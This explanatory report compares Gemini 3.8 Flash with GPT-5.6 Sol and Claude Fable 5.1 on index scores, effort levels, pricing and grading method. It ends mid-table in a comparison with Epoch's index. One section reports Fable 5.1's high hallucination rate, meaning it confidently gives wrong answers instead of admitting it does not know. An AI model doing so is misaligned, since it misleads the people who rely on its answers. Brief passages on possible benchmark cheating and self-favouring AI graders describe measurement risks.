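# How Gemini 3.8 Flash compared with Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol on benchmarks and cost

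## What did Google release, and which models was it measured against?

Gemini 3.8 Flash is a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding assistants. Google released it on 2 September 2026 as a fast and cheap model for everyday professional work. In *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber*, Google described it as "often approaching the performance of higher-cost frontier models". Frontier models are the most capable ones available from any company at a given time. The same day, the testing company Artificial Analysis gave it a score of 59 on its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of several tests, and reported an average cost of $0.58 per test task (*Google has released Gemini 3.8 Flash*, 2026). On the same version of the index (4.1.1), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 61 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 66, and both cost more per task.

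Gemini 3.8 Flash was a mid-range model, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1 were flagships, the most capable models their makers had on general sale. Google had promised its own flagship for June but had not delivered it, so the best model it could offer in September was a Flash model.

### Tokens, effort and benchmarks

Language models take in and produce text as tokens, each a short word or a piece of a longer one. Companies that sell software developers access to their models quote prices per million tokens, with one rate for input (everything the customer sends) and a higher rate for output (everything the model generates). Output includes the reasoning the model produces before its answer, so a customer may see only a short reply and still pay for many thousands of tokens of reasoning.

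Each company splits text into tokens differently, so comparing list prices across companies gives only a rough guide to what a given piece of text will cost. According to Anthropic's product documentation page *Claude Fable 5.1*, a million tokens is roughly 555,000 words on its current models, compared with about 750,000 on its older ones. Anthropic tells customers switching from the older models that the same text now produces about 30% more tokens.

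A model's effort level is a setting that controls how much it reasons before answering, and it partly determines how many tokens the model uses. More effort usually produces a better answer but costs more and takes longer. Companies offer different sets of levels. Gemini 3.8 Flash has three (low, medium and high), so "high" is its maximum. *GPT-5.6 Sol*, OpenAI's reference page for that model, lists six (none, low, medium, high, xhigh and max), with medium as the default. Claude Fable 5.1 always reasons to some degree, and its default is high. A score is hard to interpret without its effort level, since Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 52 at low effort and 59 at high on the day of its release.

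Much of what these companies now sell is the ability to do agentic tasks, in which the model works through many steps with tools instead of giving one answer. To fix a bug, for example, it might open a file, run a test, change a line and run the test again, perhaps dozens of times. At each step the software normally sends the whole history of the job back to the model as input, so the input keeps growing. The companies therefore offer a third, much lower rate for cached input, which is text the model has already processed and the company has stored. For a long agentic job, the cached rate can matter as much as the headline prices.

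A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known solutions or an agreed way to grade the results. Some benchmarks consist of exam questions. Others are agentic, such as Terminal-Bench 2.1, which OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) described as a test of command-line work that requires planning, repeated attempts and coordinating tools. Benchmarks let buyers compare models from different makers on the same work, but a test stops distinguishing the strongest models once they can solve nearly every question. Anthropic's buyer's guide, *Claude models explained*, recommends that customers then try the models on problems from their own business.

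In the same guide, Anthropic argues that a more intelligent model often costs less per task even when its price per token is higher, because it needs fewer steps and less reasoning to finish. Anthropic has an interest in this claim because it sells the most expensive of the three models, but the mechanism is plausible. It means that nobody can tell what a job will cost from list prices alone, without running it and counting the tokens.

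### The three models and their list prices

OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of partners on 26 June 2026, after the US government asked it to begin with a limited preview. General release followed on 9 July, as Polinder (2026) reported in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna*. Sol is the top of three tiers, above Terra, which OpenAI pitches as a balanced model for everyday work, and Luna, which is fast and cheap. Sol originally cost $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. On 21 August OpenAI cut this to $4 and $20, according to a price table on its developer forum, *Sol now costs over 20% less*. The cut was a promotion, which OpenAI guaranteed only until 21 November. If the input exceeds 272,000 tokens, OpenAI charges double the input rate and 1.5 times the output rate for the whole request.

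Claude Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September, a day before Gemini 3.8 Flash, priced at $10 and $50. Anthropic ranks it above Claude Opus 5 ($5 and $25), Claude Sonnet 5 ($2 and $10) and Claude Haiku 4.5 ($1 and $5), and rates it the slowest of the four. Anthropic advises most customers to start with Opus 5 and move up to Fable 5.1 for demanding reasoning and long agentic work, or when Opus 5 falls short in their own tests.

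Claude Mythos 5.1 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.1 but has fewer restrictions. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Anthropic keeps Mythos for vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences. Fable, the public version, has extra safeguards that block some requests in those fields. Developers can have another Claude model answer when Fable declines.

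Google set the price of Gemini 3.8 Flash at $0.75 and $3.75. This price is also temporary. Google announced it as an introductory rate that would run to the end of December 2026, and the standard price is double.

| | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| General release | 2 September 2026 | 9 July 2026 | 1 September 2026 |
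| Place in the maker's range | Middle tier | Flagship | Flagship |
| Input, per million tokens | $0.75 (introductory) | $4.00 (promotional) | $10.00 |
| Output, per million tokens | $3.75 (introductory) | $20.00 (promotional) | $50.00 |
| Cached input, per million tokens | $0.075 (introductory) | $0.40 (promotional) | $0.25 |
| Longest output, in tokens | about 64,000 | 128,000 | 128,000 |

*List prices in early September 2026.*

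All three companies charge five times as much for output as for fresh input, so the same price ratios apply to both. Per token, Sol cost about 5.3 times as much as Gemini 3.8 Flash, and Fable 5.1 about 13.3 times as much. A request with 100,000 tokens of fresh input and 10,000 of output would cost about 11 cents on Gemini 3.8 Flash, 60 cents on Sol and $1.50 on Fable 5.1 if each model used the same number of tokens, which in practice they do not. At Google's standard price, the ratios halve to about 2.7 and 6.7.

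The price gap between Gemini 3.8 Flash and Fable 5.1 is smaller for cached input. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic cut its cached rate by 75%, to $0.25 per million tokens, which is less than OpenAI charged for Sol and only 3.3 times Google's introductory rate. Most of the input in a long agentic job is repeated text, so the gap in what the job costs is much smaller than the gap in headline prices.

Sources disagree about where Flash sits in Google's range. Shao (2026), in *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*, an article for Fortune, called Flash the name for the smallest and fastest versions of Google's models. But Google also sells a cheaper line, Flash-Lite, for high-volume work, and *Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed*, a commentary on the May release, classed Flash as a middle tier, closer to Anthropic's Sonnet than to its Haiku. The second description fits the price lists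 better. The closest models to Gemini 3.8 Flash in the OpenAI and Anthropic ranges are GPT-5.6 Terra, at $2 and $12, and Claude Sonnet 5, at $2 and $10, and both cost somewhat more than even Flash's standard price.

A like-for-like comparison would be between Gemini 3.8 Flash and those two models. Artificial Analysis compared it with Terra and found that Terra, at its max setting, scored slightly lower and cost slightly less. The flagships are harder for Google's model to match, but Google itself compared the model with "higher-cost frontier models" in its announcement.

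### Four Flash models and no Pro

Gemini 3.8 Flash was the fourth Flash model in 106 days. Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May, at its annual developer conference. It was more capable and more expensive than earlier Flash models. The May commentary cited Artificial Analysis's finding that 3.5 Flash cost more to run through the index than Gemini 3.1 Pro, a model from the tier above, and concluded that the Flash name no longer implied a clear saving on agentic work.

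The next release, Gemini 3.6 Flash on 21 July, took half the time per task of its predecessor and scored the same (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite*, 2026). Gemini 3.7 Flash followed on 13 August and gained four points on the index. It was also the first sold at the introductory price, half of what Google had been charging for 3.6 Flash (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 3.7 Flash*, 2026). Three weeks later, 3.8 Flash added another three points at the same price per token, so all of the measured improvement since May came in August and September.

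Google had reasons to focus on its Flash models. They take less computing capacity to modify, so several research teams can try different approaches at once, according to Shao, who drew on Wall Street Journal reporting. Demand was also rising while Google's supply of computing power remained tight. Developers were putting about 22 billion tokens a minute through Google's models, up from 16 billion a quarter earlier. Google also credits part of the gain in 3.8 Flash to long-running loops in which AI agents evaluated and refined the models, though it has not said how much.

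Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), the model card or fact sheet published with the model, describes 3.8 Flash as a development of 3.7 Flash and refers readers to the older model's card for its architecture, training data and hardware. The model accepts text, images, audio and video but produces only text. Its context window, the most material it can take into account at once, is one million tokens (1,048,576 in Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.8 Flash*), and a single output can be up to about 64,000 tokens long. Its knowledge extends to March 2026 in some subjects but only to January 2025 in others. Google DeepMind recommends it for software engineering, agentic tasks and complex office work, and warns that it may use more tokens at higher effort levels.

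That warning reflects a design choice. Google says "3.8 Flash works harder", taking extra reasoning steps and calling its tools repeatedly on difficult tasks. It suggests that customers who care most about cost use a lower effort level or stay with 3.7 Flash, which is still on sale.

Google also released a second version, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, with looser limits on security work. It gave access only to approved government authorities, operators of critical infrastructure and software maintainers, through the Fairwind Program. This version is not the one that scored 59 on the index.

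Google had no new Pro model all summer. Pro is the tier above Flash and would normally compete with Sol and Fable. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google Delays Gemini 3.5 Pro Over Coding Issues*, Google said at the conference in May that Gemini 3.5 Pro was already in use inside the company and would reach customers the next month. Google did not release it in June. Bloomberg reported in July that the model was months behind schedule, partly because of weak coding. 9to5Google's *Gemini 3.5 Pro delays due to coding performance* cited Bloomberg as reporting that Google had changed the training data in late June to improve the model's coding, with disappointing results. When Google launched 3.6 Flash on 21 July, it said that 3.5 Pro was in testing.

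Google was still listing the new Pro model as "coming soon" on 3 September. The Wall Street Journal reported that Google had by then discarded internal candidates because they did not improve enough on Flash. If that is right, the quick progress of the cheaper Flash line had raised the standard for a new Pro. The newest Pro available to customers was Gemini 3.1 Pro, from February.

Gemini 3.8 Flash was therefore Google's highest-scoring model in early September, and it ranked tenth on the index. Meta's new Muse Spark 1.3 had just passed every model Google had on sale. Google never released Gemini 3.5 Pro. On 30 September it announced a larger model, Gemini 4 Argon, and a spokesperson said the company no longer planned to release 3.5 Pro, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *Google announces Gemini 4 flagship AI model after months of delays* (2026). Google first gave Argon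 to selected cybersecurity partners, then opened it to everyone on 13 October with the announcement *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026). Google therefore offered the public no flagship above Gemini 3.8 Flash for the first six weeks after that model's release.

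## How is the index score of 59 worked out?

The 59 is a weighted average of Gemini 3.8 Flash's results on nine tests, on a scale from 0 to 100. Artificial Analysis ran the tests itself, with the model at high effort. Three agentic tests make up half of the weight, so the score depends heavily on how well a model works through long jobs with tools.

### Who runs the index?

Micah Hill-Smith and George Cameron started Artificial Analysis as a side project in 2023. Hill-Smith was building an AI assistant for legal research, needed to know which model was good enough for each step, and found that nobody was comparing them all independently. The website went live in January 2024. Two years later the company had just over 20 employees, the founders said in a podcast interview, Latent Space's *Artificial Analysis* (2026). The company is based in San Francisco and lists the technology investors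 Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross and the computer scientist Andrew Ng among its backers.

The Artificial Analysis website is free to read. The company earns money from businesses that subscribe to its reports and from private testing, some of it for AI developers. Artificial Analysis (2025) advertised subscriptions from $3,000 a quarter and counted leading AI labs among its subscribers, so some of the companies it ranks may also be its customers. The founders say that nobody pays to appear in the public rankings and nobody can buy a better result.

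Artificial Analysis also works with developers before their models come out. Google gave it early access to Gemini 3.5 Flash, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026), and it tested Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemini 3.7 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before release too. It probably also had early access to Gemini 3.8 Flash, because it published results for all three effort levels on release day.

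A developer could cheat during early access by connecting the testers to a better model than the one it plans to sell. Hill-Smith told Latent Space that the company guards against this with "mystery shopper" checks, in which it opens accounts that developers cannot trace to it and reruns the tests on the public service. He said no developer has objected, because each wants to be sure that its rivals cannot cheat either.

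The founders of Artificial Analysis decided to run every test themselves because developers prompt their own models in whatever way suits them. Hill-Smith's example was Google, which gave Gemini 1.0 Ultra 32 worked examples in every topic to beat GPT-4 on a well-known exam benchmark. Artificial Analysis gives all models the same instructions, with no worked examples.

### Version 4.1.1 and its weights

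The score of 59 comes from version 4.1.1 of the index, which launched on 6 August (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 4.2 on 4 September, two days after Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash. When the company releases a new version, it replaces the old scores across its website, so it is easy to pair an old score with the new version number. Any page that gives 59 as the model's launch score on version 4.2 has made this mistake.

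The weights date from version 4.1. Artificial Analysis (2026) published them in full on 16 June:

| Test | Weight | What the model has to do | Who or what grades it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA v2 | 20% | Produce documents, spreadsheets and other files for 220 work tasks | AI judges comparing two models' work |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 16% | Complete 89 jobs on a computer's command line | Automatic tests |
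| τ³-Banking | 14% | Handle 97 customer-service cases for a simulated bank | Check of the bank's records, with some AI grading |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 12% | Answer 2,158 very hard academic questions | AI grader with an answer key |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | 8% | Recall facts from many fields | AI grader with an answer key |
| SciCode | 8% | Write Python code for 288 steps of scientific problems | Automatic tests |
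| GPQA Diamond | 6% | Answer 198 multiple-choice science questions | Automatic matching |
| AA-LCR | 6% | Answer 100 questions about long sets of documents | AI grader with an answer key |
| CritPt | 6% | Solve 70 research-level physics problems | Automatic checks on the test authors' server |
| AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | 4% | Avoid wrong answers on the same factual questions | AI grader with an answer key |

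*The index in versions 4.1 and 4.1.1. AA-Omniscience is one test with two separately weighted results.*

Version 4.1.1 kept these weights. Its list of changes includes new graders and a new edition of τ³-Banking but no reweighting. The Artificial Analysis home page listed the same nine tests around 10 August, a few days after version 4.1.1 launched.

To get the index score, Artificial Analysis multiplies each result by its weight and adds up the products:

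Index score = 0.20 × GDPval-AA + 0.16 × Terminal-Bench + 0.14 × τ³-Banking + … + 0.04 × non-hallucination

Each result is a percentage. A model that solved 50% of the Terminal-Bench jobs would earn 8 of the 16 index points possible from that test.

The agentic tests contain few tasks and carry large weights, so each task has a large effect on the index. One Terminal-Bench task is worth about 0.18 index points and one banking task about 0.14, while one question in Humanity's Last Exam is worth less than 0.006. The two-point gap between Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol equals about 11 Terminal-Bench tasks or 14 banking tasks.

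### What the tests involve

GDPval-AA v2 uses a public set of tasks that OpenAI collected from 44 occupations. In one task, the model has to draw a one-page stage plan for a touring band, with icons for the amplifiers and microphones and numbered lists of inputs and outputs. The model can search the web, run code and look at images, and it has up to 250 turns to finish. Because no answer key could cover work like this, an AI judge compares two models' files for the same task, without being told which model produced which, and picks the better submission.

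On Terminal-Bench, a job counts only if it passes all its automatic tests, with no partial credit. Artificial Analysis gives the model up to 250 rounds of commands and at least two hours per job.

In τ³-Banking, developed by the AI company Sierra, a second AI model plays a bank customer. The model being tested has to find the right rule in about 700 policy documents, then use the right tools to act on it, for example to open a dispute or issue a provisional credit. The grade depends on whether the bank's database ends up in the correct state.

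Most of the other tests are closer to exams. Each AA-LCR question comes with about 100,000 tokens of company reports, legal texts and similar documents. In CritPt, the model has to solve an unpublished physics problem and give the solution as a number, a formula or a short program. In AA-Omniscience, a model that replies that it doesn't know gains nothing on accuracy, but it avoids the lower non-hallucination result that a wrong guess would bring.

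Models do not give the same answer every time, so Artificial Analysis repeats some of the tests. According to its methodology page, it runs each Terminal-Bench job three times and each banking case and physics problem five times, then averages all the attempts so that a model gets no extra credit for one lucky success. It runs each GDPval-AA task only once.

### How an Elo rating becomes part of the score

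Artificial Analysis treats the judges' choices on GDPval-AA as wins and losses and converts them into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. A model's rating rises when it wins, and it rises more for beating a strong opponent. In version 2 of the test, a rating of 1,000 stands for the work of human experts.

The index needs a percentage, so Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating and divides by 2,000. Gemini 3.7 Flash, for example, had a rating of 1,525 in August:

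(1,525 − 500) ÷ 2,000 = 51.25%

At a weight of 20%, that gave it 10.25 index points. The human baseline converts to 25%, which is worth 5 index points, and every additional 100 Elo points add one index point.

An Elo rating measures a model's strength relative to the other models in the pool, so it can change when new models join. Claude Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1, had a rating of 1,818 in June. A month later its rating was 1,760, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026). To keep the index stable, the company fixes the rating it uses for each model at the time of testing. VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* described this practice for version 4.0. Fable 5's index score was 60 in both months.

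Raschka points out in *AA Intelligence Index* that the published ratings can keep changing after the index has fixed the ones it uses, so a total recalculated from them may differ slightly from the official one. Fixing the ratings also means that Sol's probably dates from July and Gemini 3.8 Flash's from early September, when the pool of opponents was different. A drift like Fable 5's equals about 0.6 index points, which matters when two models are only two points apart.

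### Where the gain over Gemini 3.7 Flash came from

The weights make it possible to trace an improvement back to particular tests. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 45% on τ³-Banking, 12 percentage points more than 3.7 Flash, as Artificial Analysis reported on release day. At a weight of 14%, that adds:

12 × 0.14 = 1.68 index points

The score rose about three points, from 56 to 59, so more than half of the gain came from solving roughly a dozen more of the 97 banking cases. Artificial Analysis named Terminal-Bench and GDPval-AA as the other main sources.

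The gains in the previous upgrade, from 3.6 Flash to 3.7 Flash, were spread more evenly across benchmarks. Artificial Analysis reported gains of 8 percentage points on Terminal-Bench, 103 Elo points on GDPval-AA and 3 percentage points on τ³-Banking. These convert to about 1.3, 1.0 and 0.4 index points, or 2.7 of the 4 points the model gained overall.

Customers whose work is unlike customer service should therefore expect less improvement from moving to 3.8 Flash than the three-point rise suggests. The model still failed more than half of its attempts at the banking test.

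### How precise is the score?

Artificial Analysis rounds its headline scores to whole numbers, so a 59 can be anything from 58.5 to just under 59.5, and a 61 anything from 60.5 to just under 61.5. The true gap between Gemini 3.8 Flash and Sol could be anywhere from one to three points, even before allowing for chance.

The announcement of the 59 included no margin of error. In the January interview, Hill-Smith said the company repeats its tests enough times to put the index's 95% confidence interval within one point either way. Version 3 was in use at the time, and versions 4.1 and 4.1.1 rely much more on long agentic tasks, so the one-point margin is best read as the company's target. If it held for version 4.1.1, the margin on the difference between two models would be about 1.4 points. A two-point gap would then be slightly larger than chance alone would normally produce, and a seven-point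 gap far larger.

Some of the individual tests allow a rough check. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, which shows results from November, gives 95% margins of 18 to 27 Elo points for the leading models. Under the version 4.1.1 formula, that would be 0.2 to 0.3 index points. τ³-Banking has 97 cases, each attempted five times. Treating all 485 attempts as independent gives a margin of about 4.4 percentage points around Gemini's 45%, or 0.6 index points. That overstates the variation between runs, because a model will pass some cases every time and fail others every time. On the same assumption, the margin on the 12-point gain over 3.7 Flash is about 6 points, so the improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance.

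These margins cover only variation between runs. They don't include grading mistakes, and AI models do much of the grading. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna grades Humanity's Last Exam, AA-LCR and AA-Omniscience, which together carry 30% of the weight. An AI model also grades GDPval-AA, which brings the AI-graded share to half of the index. Another AI model plays the customer in τ³-Banking and helps grade the result.

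An AI grader might favour models from its own family. Luna has little opportunity to do this when it only checks whether an answer matches the answer key, and Artificial Analysis chose it because it agreed closely with human graders. The risk is greater on GDPval-AA, where the judge decides which of two pieces of work is better. On that benchmark, the company hides the models' names and rotates between judges from different developers. It found no sign of such favouritism in the single Google judge it used for an earlier edition.

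Two known faults also affected the scores of 2 September. In the AA-LCR answer key, 16 of the 100 answers needed correcting, and the SciCode grader failed correct programs that took more than 60 seconds to run. Artificial Analysis fixed both in version 4.2. A model wrongly marked down on all 16 AA-LCR questions would have lost just under one index point. All the models faced the same faults, so the effect on the gaps between them was probably much smaller.

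Another weakness of the index is its use of public test questions. Only CritPt and AA-Omniscience, with 18% of the weight between them, relied mainly on questions or solutions that developers could not look up. Hill-Smith said that developers aim for whatever people measure, but did not accuse anyone of training models on the answers. Aiming for a popular test can raise scores on it faster than the models' general ability improves. Gemini 3.8 Flash made its largest gain on τ³-Banking, a public test, so some of that gain may not carry over to other customer-service work.

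The score also depends on which tests the index includes. In August, Gemini 3.7 Flash led AutomationBench-AA, a test of routine work in office software, with 62.7% against 51.2% for Sol. On AA-Briefcase, a test of long business projects, it had a rating of 1,132, while Sol had reached 1,495 in July. Neither test counted towards the index until September. Adding AutomationBench-AA would have helped Google's model against Sol, but adding AA-Briefcase would have hurt it.

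### What the August regrading changed

Sol scored 59 when OpenAI released it in July, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026). By September its score was 61. The score rose with version 4.1.1 of the index, which replaced the graders on three tests and moved τ³-Banking to a new edition. The old banking grader had sometimes failed models that ran into trouble partway through a case but recovered. Together the four tests make up 44% of the index.

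Other models' scores rose too:

| Model and effort level | Version 4.1 (July) | Version 4.1.1 (August–September) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (max) | 59 | 61 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (max) | 55 | 57 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (max) | 51 | 52 |
| GLM-5.2 (max) | 51 | 53 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash (high) | 50 | 52 |

*GLM-5.2 is a model from the Chinese company Z AI. Willison (2026) gives Luna's score of 52.*

Artificial Analysis said that most models moved by less than a point and that Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 rose the most, by 2.7 points. Four of the five models in the table rose by two points. Rounding explains part of this, since a rise of just over one point can show up as two, but those four must still have moved by more than most models.

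Regrading raised Sol's score from 59 in July to 61, which put it two points ahead of Gemini 3.8 Flash when the same graders scored both models. Comparing Sol's July score with Gemini's September score therefore gives a false tie at 59. The September announcement can give the same impression because it compared Gemini with Sol at xhigh effort, where Sol also scored 59, while Sol's 61 was at max effort.

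Google's apparent progress depends on which scores are compared. Gemini 3.8 Flash appears nine points better than 3.6 Flash if one uses the latter's July score of 50, but seven points better if one uses its regraded score of 52. The earlier change from version 4.0 to 4.1 had a larger effect in the other direction, lowering Gemini 3.5 Flash's score from 55 in May to 50 in July. Compared with that May score, 3.8 Flash looks only four points better, even though 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash scored the same when Artificial Analysis tested them on the same version.

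## How far behind GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1 was it?

With each model at its highest effort level, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored two points below GPT-5.6 Sol and seven below Claude Fable 5.1. The gap to Fable 5.1 is too large to be due to chance. The gap to Sol is much less certain, and it closed when Sol ran one effort level lower.

### Scores at each effort level

Artificial Analysis published scores for all three of Gemini's effort levels on release day, one day after it reported on Fable 5.1 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Both sets of results come from version 4.1.1 of the index, so they can be compared directly.

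| Model | Effort level | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | max | 66 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | xhigh | 65 |
| Claude Opus 5 | max | 63 |
| Claude Fable 5 | max | 62 |
| Grok 4.6 | high | 61 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | max | 61 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | high | 59 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | xhigh | 59 |
| Grok 4.6 | medium | 59 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | low | 58 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | medium | 57 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | max | 57 |
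| Muse Spark 1.2 | xhigh | 57 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | low | 52 |

*Index version 4.1.1, 1 and 2 September 2026. Grok 4.6 is a model from Elon Musk's company xAI.*

The headline figures of 59, 61 and 66 are for each model at its top setting, which is "high" for Gemini and "max" for the other two.

Sol beat Gemini only at its top level, and one level down, at xhigh, it tied Gemini at 59. A developer who left Sol at its default level, medium, probably got slightly weaker results than Gemini gave at high. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.8 Flash vs GPT-5.6 Sol* later put Sol at 39 on medium and Gemini at 41 on high, using version 4.3.2 of the index, which has harder tests and gives lower scores.

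Lowering Fable 5.1's reasoning level narrowed its lead over Gemini much less. Fable 5.1 lost only one point between max and xhigh, and at its lowest level it still scored 58, one point below Gemini at its highest. Gemini's score fell by two points from high to medium and by another five from medium to low.

### Why 66 is not the score of one model

Fable 5.1 did not answer every question in its test, because its safeguards block some requests. Artificial Analysis ran the index with Anthropic's default fallback on, which passes blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Opus 5. It found that those two models produced about 4% of the output tokens.

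The score of 66 therefore measures a system of three models. It is a fair guide for customers who use the same fallback, but it is too high for those who leave it off, because they would get refusals where the tested system gave answers.

The earlier Claude Fable 5 worked in a similar way. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explained that testers could either let Opus 4.8 retry a declined request or count the refusal as a failure. Vals AI, another testing company, scored Fable 5 both ways. The overall score hardly changed, at 75.14 with the retries and 74.92 without, but the score on GPQA, the set of multiple-choice science questions, dropped from 93.18% to 55.56%.

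GPQA has a weight of 6% in version 4.1.1, so a drop of that size would lower Fable 5.1's index score by about 2.3 points. Fable 5.1 would still be ahead of Sol, though refusals on the other science questions in the index could lower its score further.

It is hard to tell whether Fable 5.1 used fallback models less often than Fable 5. Fable 5 used them on roughly 8% of index tasks, but the 4% figure for Fable 5.1 is a share of tokens. A short science question uses far fewer tokens than a long agentic task, so 4% of tokens could represent more than 4% of tasks.

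The fallbacks were more common for some kinds of task than others. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5 fell back on only 2% of tasks in GDPval-AA, a test of office work. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Fable 5 fell back on questions about biology, chemistry and the life sciences, which are common in academic tests but rare in office work. The fallback therefore matters much more to a biology laboratory than to a company that wants a model to write reports.

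The fallback may also have lowered the score, since both stand-ins are weaker than Fable 5.1. The effect is probably small, because Opus 5 scored 63 on its own, more than either Sol or Gemini.

### Where Fable 5.1 was ahead

Only part of the test-by-test breakdown from early September is still available. It is fullest for Fable 5.1:

| Test | Fable 5.1's result | Index points earned | Points possible |
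|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 91.4% | 14.6 | 16 |
| GDPval-AA v2 | 1,853 Elo | 13.5 | 20 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 59.1% | 7.1 | 12 |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | 67.2% | 5.4 | 8 |
| SciCode | 62.0% | 5.0 | 8 |
| AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | 27.4% | 1.1 | 4 |
| The other four tests together | about 60% | 19.3 | 32 |

*Claude Fable 5.1 at max effort, with fallback. The points are calculated from the published results and weights, and the last row is what remains of the 66.*

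GDPval-AA probably accounts for more of Gemini's seven-point deficit than any other test. Gemini 3.7 Flash had a rating of 1,525 there, 328 below Fable 5.1, which is equivalent to 3.3 index points. Gemini 3.8 Flash closed some of that gap. Its total score was about three points higher than 3.7 Flash's, and the banking test supplied 1.7 of them. Even if the other 1.3 points all came from GDPval-AA, its new rating would be about 1,655, still roughly 200 Elo points, or two index points, behind Fable 5.1.

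GDPval-AA would then explain between 2 and 3.3 of the seven points. On the usual chess scale, a lead of 200 to 328 Elo points means the judges would prefer Fable 5.1's work about 76% to 87% of the time. Because Artificial Analysis rounds its index scores, the lower end of the estimated lead could be off by as much as 100 Elo points.

Fable 5.1 was also ahead on academic questions and factual recall. It scored 59.1% on Humanity's Last Exam and 67.2% for accuracy on AA-Omniscience, beating the previous records of 55.5% and 65.4%. Fable 5 held both records, so neither Sol nor Gemini 3.7 Flash can have scored higher than the old figures. Gemini 3.8 Flash improved mainly on agentic tests, so it almost certainly trailed Fable 5.1 on these two tests as well.

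Fable 5.1's leads on Terminal-Bench and SciCode were narrow, according to Artificial Analysis, which compared it with every model tested by 1 September. Fable 5.1 scored 91.4% on Terminal-Bench, so no model could beat it there by more than 8.6 percentage points.

Gemini scored 45% on the banking test, which earned it 6.3 of the 14 possible points. To reach 59 overall, it must have averaged about 61% on the rest of the index, so customer service was still one of its weaker areas.

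### Hallucination, Fable 5.1's weak spot

The hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience measures how often a model gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it didn't know, counting only the questions it did not get right.

Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy that Artificial Analysis had measured, but its hallucination rate was 72.6%, up from 63.6% for Fable 5. It attempted 93.4% of the questions, compared with 87.8% for Opus 5. It answered about 24% of all questions incorrectly.

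This habit of guessing slightly lowered Fable 5.1's index score. Compared with Fable 5, its better accuracy added 0.14 points, but its higher hallucination rate took away 0.36. A model that guessed less could score higher on this measure, which makes up 4% of the index, even if it answered fewer questions correctly. The most accurate of these models may not be the safest choice for someone who needs a model to recall facts from memory and cannot check the answers.

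### Where Gemini matched or beat Sol

The best evidence on how Gemini and Sol differed by type of work comes from version 4.3.2. Artificial Analysis combines its test results into separate indexes for six professional fields. Sol's overall lead had grown to six points (47 to 41) by that version, so these results probably make Sol look stronger against Gemini than the 2 September results did.

Even so, Gemini at high beat Sol at max on legal work, 52 to 50. Sol led by one point in economics (53 to 52), two in finance and accounting, and three in healthcare. Its largest leads were six points, in engineering (49 to 43) and in strategy and operations (54 to 48).

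The law and finance indexes draw on the same seven tests, yet Gemini was two points ahead in one and two points behind in the other. The difference must come from how Artificial Analysis weights or selects the material for each field. Different weighting or selection could also reverse a two-point lead on the main index.

### Tenth place

Gemini 3.8 Flash ranked tenth on the index on 3 September, Shao reported in Fortune. That ranking must count each model once, at its best setting, because Gemini would have ranked lower if each effort level of Fable 5.1 and the other leading models had been listed separately.

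Six of the nine models above Gemini 3.8 Flash are easy to identify. Fable 5.1, Opus 5, Fable 5, Sol and Grok 4.6 all had higher scores in the first two days of September, and Meta's new Muse Spark 1.3 had overtaken every Google model.

The other three are less certain. On 4 September, Artificial Analysis ranked the companies using its new version 4.2 and placed Google seventh, behind Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, SpaceXAI (the maker of Grok) and two Chinese companies, Moonshot and Z AI. The same update included OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra, which scored four points more than Sol. Astra and one model from each of the Chinese companies would complete the list. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a strong candidate, as it was within three points of Fable 5 in July, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). But version 4.2 used different tests, and some of these models may have been behind Gemini the day before.

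Gemini ranked tenth, but four of the models above it (Opus 5, Fable 5, Sol and Grok 4.6) were within four points, so a gain of two or three points could have moved it up several places. Three of the six known models above it came from Anthropic.

### Did another index give the same order?

The research group Epoch AI publishes its own combined measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many benchmarks on a single scale. Its data from 1 September included Sol but neither of the other two models, which were too new. Their predecessors can stand in for them:

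| Model | Epoch index | 90% interval | Artificial Analysis index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 | 62 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.1 | 158.7 to 164.4 | 61 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 155.2 to 159.6 | 56 |
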